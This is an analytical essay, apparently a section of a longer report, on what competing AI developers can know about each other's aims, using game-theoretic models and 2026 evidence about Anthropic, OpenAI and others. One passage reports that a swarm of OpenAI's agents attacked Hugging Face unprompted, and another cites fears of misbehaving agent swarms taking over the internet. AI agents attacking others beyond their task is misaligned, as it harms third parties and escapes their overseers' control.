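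Suppose that proving caution means opening training records that contain trade secrets, which lowers a developer's payoff by 1.5. A cautious developer that disclosed to every rival would average 3.2 − 1.5 = 1.7, so it would do better to stay silent and get 2. If a secure system released the records only when both developers had proved that they were cautious, a cautious developer would average 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.3, because it would lose the 1.5 only when it got restraint in return.

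Test results are also less convincing when a developer can choose which ones to publish. Suppose a cautious developer passes a certain test 80% of the time and a competitive one 20% of the time. A rival that was 60% sure a developer was cautious would become 86% sure after seeing it pass a single test. If the developer could have run the test ten times in private and published only one pass, the rival would be just 63% sure, which is too little for restraint. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more. The sender does worse than if it could commit to running no more, provided that it could benefit from selective publication and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments are possible.

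### Disclosure on conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the general theory of conditional disclosure. Each player submits a *device*, such as a computer program, that chooses the player's action and whether to disclose the player's type. Both decisions can depend on the other players' devices. The paper assumes that any type a device discloses is true.

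The main example is a dispute over territory in which country 1 offers country 2 a share and country 2 either accepts or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. To see why country 1 can't just ask, suppose that the territory is worth 1, that war costs each side 0.1, and that country 2 would win 80% of the time if strong and 40% if weak. Country 2 would then accept no less than 0.7 if strong and no less than 0.3 if weak. If country 1 thinks country 2 has a 20% chance of being strong, it expects to get 0.58 on average by offering 0.3, but only 0.3 by offering 0.7. It therefore offers 0.3, and the two countries fight whenever country 2 is strong.

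No mediator who relies on unverified reports can guarantee peace. If there is never a war, country 2 will make whichever report earns it the larger share, so it must get the same share on average whether it is strong or weak. That share must be at least 0.7 to satisfy a strong country 2. Country 1 would then get at most 0.3, but it expects 0.42 from fighting an opponent of unknown strength, so it would refuse.

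Country 2 could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 1 would not risk attacking without knowing where the weak point was, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong country 2 would therefore refuse inspection. It also has little to gain from inspection, since country 1 could respond by offering exactly 0.7, which is no better for country 2 than war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses settings in which a fully informed counterpart would likewise leave the disclosing side with the bare minimum. In some equilibria, the side that can disclose evidence does worse than if it had none.

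Conditional devices solve both problems. Country 2 could set its device to reveal everything only if country 1's device is committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering 0.75 to a strong country 2 or 0.3 to a weak one. A strong country 2 would get 0.75 instead of 0.7, a weak one would do as well as before, and country 1's average would rise from 0.58 to 0.61. A weak country 2 couldn't pass as strong to get the larger offer, because its device can't disclose a false type.

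DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such games. In equilibrium, the players can achieve any feasible payoffs, including efficient ones, that give every type at least as much as it could secure if the others joined in punishing it. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, for devices that cannot disclose types, also required that no player would gain by misreporting its type. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's equilibria, every player discloses its type and plays an agreed part. If one player submits a different device, the others share their information with each other but not with that player, because some punishments work only on someone who lacks the information.

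Two developers choosing between restraint and aggression do not need the disclosure half of the device, because the exact-copy program already gives both a payoff of 4 whatever their types. Disclosure matters when the best outcome depends on the types, as it does when developers divide profits or decide whose project should continue.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend the more robust program, which cooperates with a small probability ε without checking its counterpart. Otherwise, their version checks whether the other players disclose their types as well as whether they cooperate. It is slightly open to exploitation. If ε is 1%, a player could gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff by switching to another program.

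Each player must also be able to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour, without the code revealing the private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they could read each other fully but report only what the devices had agreed to disclose. They acknowledge that neither institutions nor AI systems at the time had the necessary transparency and ability to commit, and that separately trained agents might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

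The theorem doesn't require players to know a rival's type in advance but, like Harsanyi's method, it still requires common knowledge of the prior, the possible types and their payoffs. Players must also expect the same equilibrium when many are possible. The theorem's assumption that types can be verified is especially hard to meet for developers' aims, because there may be no document or test that proves what a developer wants, whereas inspectors can count a country's tanks.

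### What conduct shows about aims

Without proof of a developer's aims, observers can look to its record. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's aims from its behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every choice is then equally good. Observers can exclude such trivial answers, but they still have to make assumptions about the agent's aims or how it makes decisions.

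The running example has the same difficulty. If a developer trains an aggressive agent because it expects aggression, its payoff from lone aggression could be anything, since that payoff doesn't affect its choice. Restraint is more informative. If a rival knows that the developer held back when it was 80% confident that the rival would too, the rival can conclude that lone aggression is worth at most 3.5 to the developer. If the rival doesn't know how confident the developer was, it can conclude only that the payoff is at most 4.

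In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), Clifton shows that the problem can persist however much data an observer has. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder rejects any share below 0.2. It might hate unfair treatment, or it might be building a reputation to get better offers later. Let F be the weight it puts on unfairness and I what it expects to gain later by rejecting an offer. It accepts a share below 0.4 only if the share exceeds F + I, so F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 produce the same choices as F = 0.05 and I = 0.15.

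The difference matters when both players know that they are meeting for the last time. Reputation no longer matters then, so the first kind of responder accepts anything above 0.15 and the second anything above 0.05. A proposer that is 90% sure it faces the second kind should offer just over 0.05, which earns it about 0.855 on average, compared with about 0.85 from the safer offer of just over 0.15. If the responder is the first kind, it refuses and both get nothing. The proposer could have watched a million earlier rounds without discovering its mistake, because its 90% estimate comes entirely from its prior.

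An AI developer that has held back with every model so far may value restraint itself, or it may value its reputation for restraint and hold back only until a model is worth more than that reputation. Reckless conduct can be ambiguous too. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute unsafe choices in their laboratory race to competitive dynamics and responses to rivals, and stress that participants did not have to be generally risk-seeking to make them.

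Beliefs about risk add a further ambiguity. In the crackdown example, lone aggression had a payoff of 3 because a lead was worth 6 and the chance of a crackdown was 50%. Other combinations of value and probability give the same payoff, and so the same training choice in every situation, but developers with different combinations would respond differently to news. Suppose reliable evidence shows all three developers that the chance of a crackdown is only 20%.

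| Value of a lead | Initial estimate of crackdown risk | Payoff from lone aggression | Payoff after the news | Type after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 20% | 3 | 3 | Cautious |
| 6 | 50% | 3 | 4.8 | Competitive |
| 10 | 70% | 3 | 8 | Competitive |

A rival that knew only the initial payoff of 3 would have predicted all three developers' choices correctly until the news arrived, and then been wrong about two of them.

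*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide computing power between performance and safety. One parameter represents how bad a disaster would be for a developer, and another how much safety it believes a given amount of computing power will produce. The model assumes that developers know each other's beliefs exactly. It defines a developer as safety-conscious if it believes that safety takes a lot of computing power to achieve. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually makes a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes a disaster more likely. The benefit is also unreliable under other definitions of safety-consciousness. A government would therefore need to know why a developer was careful, as well as how careful it was.

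### Whether more knowledge is always better

Even if developers could reveal everything, the result would not necessarily be safer. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the *enmity* between teams.

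For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know no one's capabilities, including their own. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones cut corners, so the risk is high only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if its closest rival is nearly as capable. In the third row, where there is less enmity and a narrow range of capabilities, teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases as teams learn more about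 each other.

In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, with a *decisiveness* parameter m that determines how much a lead matters. At m = 6, a state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time, and at m = 20 it wins about 88% of the time. In the paper's main simulation, public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, laggards that can see they are far behind have little reason to cut corners, and close rivals gain less from doing so.

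Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure of capabilities might have prevented the missile race of the 1950s. They recount that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and rapidly built up its forces. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

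Information about capabilities can also make agreements easier. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by letting firms pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms skimp less on safety. Firms often have more reason to make the pledge when they know each other's capabilities.

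None of these results concerns knowledge of developers' aims. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same known enmity, and Emery-Xu and colleagues keep enmity fixed in their main model and treat decisiveness as common knowledge. In one extension, states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and the race is safer when they mind it more on average. That result shows the effect of changing states' aims, not of changing what they know about each other's aims. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden progress concerns what firms have built.

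The general warning applies to aims too, because learning about a rival can change a developer's choice in a way that leaves both worse off. But the thresholds don't apply, because they depend on how close two competitors are, and aims have no equivalent of being narrowly ahead. For aims, the answer comes from the running example's earlier comparison of private and known aims. The table averages the payoffs from that comparison over both types of developer and adds the chance of mutual aggression.

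| Chance that each developer is competitive | Mutual aggression if aims are private | Mutual aggression if aims are known | Average payoff if private | Average payoff if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 36% | 3.44 | 3.28 |
| 40% | 100% | 64% | 2 | 2.72 |

Revealing everyone's aims lets pairs of cautious developers avoid a race when competitive developers are common. When competitive developers are rarer, it mainly leads cautious developers to stop holding back against competitive rivals, which protects the cautious developers but makes mutual aggression nine times as likely. If the greatest danger to outsiders comes from two aggressive agents meeting, they would be safer in this second case if the developers knew less about each other.

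## What competing AI developers know about each other

Real AI developers know far less about each other than the players in these models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement dated November 30, 2026, OpenAI complains that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A company's aims are harder to observe than its safety standards, so a developer that doesn't know its rivals' standards is unlikely to know their aims.

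Evidence about those aims comes from public documents, statements by companies' leaders, and actions by a company that required it to give something up. It may show how a developer ranks the outcomes, how strongly it prefers one to another, or how dangerous it thinks AI is. Most of it concerns how fast companies build AI, not what kind of agent they train, so slowing down is the nearest real counterpart to choosing a restrained agent. Rivals may also all know about a public statement but not believe it.

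### A prospectus and a legal duty

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described itself in unusual detail when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. It must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its official purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

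Rivals can learn from this what Anthropic must take into account, but not how much weight it gives to each consideration. The weights can decide what kind of developer it is. Suppose that a company with such a duty is considering aggression against a restrained rival, which would be worth 6 to its stockholders and 1 to everyone else. All the other outcomes are worth the same to both groups as in the running example. If the company gives its stockholders a weight of w and everyone else a weight of 1 − w, its payoff from lone aggression is

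6w + (1 − w) = 1 + 5w.

This is 3 with a weight of 0.4, which makes the company cautious, and 5 with a weight of 0.8, which makes it competitive. A rival that had read the charter and agreed with every number could not tell whether the company was cautious or competitive.

Investors can sue a company whose prospectus misleads them, so a prospectus is not quite cheap talk. But Anthropic made few enforceable promises about its purpose in its prospectus. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the 318-page document and quotes Anthropic's warning that it cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose.

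In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Six weeks before the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had told a general audience in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company tried to put prudence before profit. Both of Anthropic's accounts may be honest, since a company naturally stresses different things to investors and to the public, but a rival has to guess which better describes how it makes decisions.

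### What the leaders agreed on in September

Amodei's essay called on the industry to slow improvements in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to giving evaluators that access.

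The leaders of three rival developers replied within days. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and said his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path and connected it to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Outlook India cautions in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

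Since these leaders were answering Amodei in public, it is plausibly common knowledge among the four companies that all their leaders have spoken in favour of more restraint. The companies can learn less about each other's payoffs from this than it might seem.

A developer that says "We would slow down if others did" may mean that it would accept a rule that binds everyone. Both the cautious and the competitive developers in the running example would accept such a rule, because both prefer mutual restraint to mutual aggression. The developer may instead mean that it would hold back voluntarily once it was sure that its rivals were doing so. Only a cautious developer would do that, but a competitive one would gain from claiming that it would.

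Most of the leaders' proposals concern binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day as OpenAI's statement, outlines legislation that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. According to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), Amodei argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. OpenAI wants shared standards so that more careful companies do not fall behind. Even if both companies are sincere, their support for such rules doesn't show whether either is cautious or competitive.

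A company could also support such rules for commercial reasons. It might welcome a limit on the leaders' pace to gain time to catch up or, if it was ahead, expensive testing requirements that smaller rivals could not afford. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules for its own benefit. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions readers who took the September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale, though he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value.

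The essays are more informative about beliefs. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the internet. He also thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In November he wrote that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices could make it very small.

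This last belief could make a worried developer more willing to race. Suppose that a lead is worth 6 to each of two developers, or 0 if it ends in disaster. Each trusts its own methods more than its rival's, and puts the chance of disaster at one sixth if it leads and one half if its rival leads. Each therefore expects 5 from being aggressive alone, which makes both competitive. But if each assumes that its rival shares its low opinion of the rival's methods, it will calculate that a lead is worth only 3 to the rival and expect the rival to be cautious. Both would be wrong, even though they agree that careless AI development is dangerous.

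### What it cost to slow down

A developer's conduct may be better evidence of its preferences than its essays are. OpenAI reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this set it back against competitors. If so, its willingness to accept that setback is evidence of how strongly it prefers safety to speed, and also of how dangerous it thought the models were.

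But a developer that cared only about profit might have done the same. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had asked them to. A second attack could have brought lawsuits, stricter regulation and the loss of customers, which are all good commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem.

The pause is also hard to fit into the running example. A cautious developer needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back, but OpenAI says it doesn't know its rivals' standards. It may have been confident about their conduct anyway. Or holding back may have been its best choice whatever they did, because it couldn't safely use the models until it had improved its safeguards. In that case, the pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model it could control that would put it ahead.

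Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice two months later. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to a security incident, which is one possible explanation for OpenAI's pause.

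Someone relying on the prospectus might not have expected this. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from it that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did.

Starting the next model late could be expensive for Anthropic, which depends heavily on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites the prospectus as saying that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. But UA.News notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time.

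Other motives could also have produced the delay. Part of its purpose was to make the model harder to steal, which any company would want for a valuable product. Anthropic's shares had also started trading only eleven days before the announcement. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they had fallen below their offering price the previous week and rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading doesn't show what investors were thinking, but if they reward caution, a competitive developer can afford to imitate a cautious one.

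The length of the waiting period is also ambiguous. Parekh contrasts Anthropic's 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. A developer might choose a short wait for itself and ask for a longer one for everybody because it is cautious but afraid of holding back alone, or because it is competitive and wants to look cautious while giving up little.

The more likely a competitive developer would have been to delay too, the less the delay should reassure a rival. Suppose the rival started out 50% sure that Anthropic was cautious and thought a cautious developer would delay in this situation 80% of the time. If it thought a competitive developer would delay 20% of the time, it should now be 80% sure that Anthropic is cautious. If it thought a competitive developer would delay 50% of the time, because of the other motives, it should be only about 62% sure, which is less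 than the two-thirds that a cautious developer needs in the running example.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a company's accounts don't show the money it chose not to earn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

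Developers also receive some evidence privately. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which would give the other companies a false idea of the practice's importance. As in the email game, the sender can't be sure what the receiver has learned, so the result is at best mutual knowledge.

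| Evidence | What it bears on | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's duty to balance profit and public benefit | Which outcomes matter to it, but not how much | The duty is plausibly common knowledge, but the weights are private |
| Leaders' support for binding rules | Whether they rank mutual restraint above mutual racing | The support is plausibly common knowledge, but the motives are private |
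| Amodei's warnings | Beliefs about risk | The warnings are plausibly common knowledge, but rivals may doubt that he acts on them |
| OpenAI's pause | Beliefs about risk, and perhaps strength of preference | The announcement is plausibly common knowledge, but the cost and full reasons are private |
| Anthropic's delay | Strength of preference and beliefs about risk | The announcement is plausibly common knowledge, but the cost is private |
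| What recruits tell other companies | Strength of preference for particular practices | At best mutual knowledge |
| What a company would gain by racing while its rivals held back | Whether it is cautious or competitive | Private |

### Prisoner's Dilemma or coordination game

People disagree about whether the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma between competitive companies or a coordination game between cautious ones. The answer depends on what a company would gain by racing while the others held back, and no developer has published an estimate of that gain.

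Much of the commercial evidence describes what happens to a company that holds back while the others race. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. In the running example, holding back while the others race is worth 0 to cautious and competitive developers alike, so these warnings are consistent with either game.

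Anthropic's dependence on new models is better evidence for a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it suggests that a company that kept releasing models while its rivals paused would win many of the rivals' customers. A company can also take the danger seriously and still want to race, because it would keep most of the profit from a lead while people everywhere would share the harm from a disaster. In the numerical version of the RAND model, a country gains by accelerating alone if the extra risk lowers its payoff by less than 2. If the players were companies, a disaster could do far more harm than that to the world while lowering the responsible company's payoff by less than 2. Each company also has less reason to hold back if it thinks that several others would take its place.

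The case for a coordination game is strongest when a disaster would leave nobody to enjoy the profits. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If they mean this, each company would hold back at some level of risk. But neither has said what that level is, and Amodei currently considers stopping infeasible and undesirable.

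The developers' responses to each other look more like coordination. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise. Amodei describes such imitation as a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also has to race to build more powerful AI to lead by example, and that other companies imitate this too. In a coordination game, developers would match each other both in acting responsibly and in racing. However, players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may also match each other, because each expects the others to punish it if it doesn't. And admitting evaluators is probably a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so a company might match a rival that admits evaluators but not one that slows down.

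Standard games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma may not fit an industry whose developers have different payoffs. When a cautious developer knows that its rival is competitive, both race, as they would in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But persuading the competitive developer that the danger is greater than it had thought might be enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium. If both developers were competitive, persuading only one would not be enough.

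A direct test would require a company's rivals to slow down visibly while the company remained free to race. The short pauses of 2026 come close, but outsiders would have to know that a company had seen a chance to get ahead and deliberately passed it up.

### Who decides what a company wants

Several groups may share control of a company, so treating it as one player with one utility function is a convenient simplification. At Anthropic, an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters. The Los Angeles Times concludes that ordinary investors will have no say in how the company is run, though they can still sell their shares.

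A company may not have a utility function even if its directors each have clear and stable aims. For example, three directors might vote on whether to release a model now, delay it for six weeks or delay it for a year.

| Director's view | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any delay is too expensive | Release now | Six weeks | A year |
| Six weeks would fix most problems | Six weeks | A year | Release now |
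| Only a long delay would do any good | A year | Release now | Six weeks |

Suppose a majority of a developer's directors prefers releasing a model now to waiting six weeks, a majority prefers waiting six weeks to waiting a year, and a majority prefers waiting a year to releasing it now. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because each option would need a higher utility than the next, and the last would need a higher utility than the first. If the directors vote on two options at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes. To predict the result, a rival that knew every director's preferences would also have to know who set that order.

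Control can also change hands. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a transition begins if, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three founders remain in the group that holds the special share. After another 450 days, that share and the employees' special shares lose their effect, and the holders get nothing for them. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust until then, and the trust would run the company afterwards. Rivals could see the change coming about a year and a half ahead, but they would have to guess what the trustees wanted. Mowshowitz expects the trust to provide good corporate governance rather than act mainly as a guardian of AI safety.

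Staff may disagree with the people who run their company. Sharma reports that the Anthropic scientist Jacob Coxon resigned after warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Jon Benton, another employee who left, said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. A rival can learn from such departures that a company's staff are divided, but not how the disagreement will affect the company's next decision. Staff can also influence a company by threatening to leave, so its aims may depend partly on which employees it needs to keep.

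Companies may have a stake in a rival's success. Yeni Şafak points out that Google and Amazon are both shareholders, suppliers and resellers of Anthropic, and Google also develops competing models. In the RAND model, a player that accelerates alone gains 2, not counting the risk. If a stake in the winner raised the loser's payoff from 2 to 4, that gain would fall to 1.5, and mutual restraint would become an equilibrium at a lower level of risk. An outsider who knew only that two companies were competing would overestimate how much each wanted to beat the other.

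### Secrecy, competition law and China

Sharing information would be the simplest way for developers to learn more about each other, but much of it is commercially valuable. OpenAI says it published its progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the competitive sensitivity. Rivals can use the figures to judge OpenAI's capabilities but not its goals. The law can also restrict disclosure. When the Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about its prospectus, the company declined to comment, citing the "quiet period" rules for companies selling shares.

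Embedded evaluators could get around some of this secrecy. Amodei wants them to report incidents, help assess how models are trained, and check whether companies keep their safety commitments. In November he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them. If the evaluators published their findings, competitors could learn that a company had kept a promise without seeing its trade secrets. But they would not learn why, or whether the company would make the same promise about its next model.

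Competition law makes direct talks between developers risky. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to limit output can be illegal, and exchanging sensitive plans can cause legal trouble. Two companies that agreed to slow down, or privately told each other when they meant to resume training, might be accused of either. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Until they have that support, developers may have to rely on public announcements, because they cannot easily ask each other the detailed private questions that would show whether a rival was serious.

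The rivalry between the United States and China adds governments with their own aims. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". He also reports that Chinese leader Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's appeal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

A proposal can be widely known even though people disagree about its author's aims. Amodei proposed cooperation with China on safety. The heads of three American competitors welcomed the proposal in public, while Chinese critics saw it as a hostile act. Chinese readers had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its export controls and has written that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. The proposal could have come from someone who feared AI or from someone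 who mainly wanted to preserve America's lead.

Amodei welcomed an incident-reporting hotline that the American and Chinese governments have agreed on. The hotline could help both governments learn about the same accidents and bring their estimates of the danger closer together, but they would still need another way to judge each other's aims.

Beliefs about China's progress also affect how much American companies think they can slow down without losing their lead. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models, some of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead if it postponed the next model by the same amount. Alberto, by contrast, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten American dominance.

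### How far commercial motives go

An analyst may predict a good deal without resolving any of this, because some commercial pressures are obvious. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and nearly all of it comes from AI. Yeni Şafak reports that the company has committed to paying at least $417 billion for computing, or nearly 13 years of revenue at that pace. Anthropic therefore has to keep producing models that customers will pay for. Every rival can see this and can see that the others see it too.

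Assuming only that AI companies want to make money would have been enough to predict frequent releases and price competition. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. The same assumption would also explain why companies would rather have rules that bind their rivals than make sacrifices alone. When a decision offers a large profit and little danger, exactly how much a company cares about safety hardly affects its choice.

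The assumption is less useful when a decision involves serious risk, since a company can lose money by being careless. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and results. According to International Business Times, it also warned that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than it could insure against.

Suppose a company interested only in profit would earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model now instead of after more testing, but an early release might cause an incident costing it $200 billion. If it puts the chance of an incident at 3%, the expected loss is $6 billion, so it releases the model. If it puts the chance at 7%, the expected loss is $14 billion, so it waits. A rival that knew the company's finances and was certain it cared only about profit still could not predict the decision without knowing the company's estimate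 of the risk.
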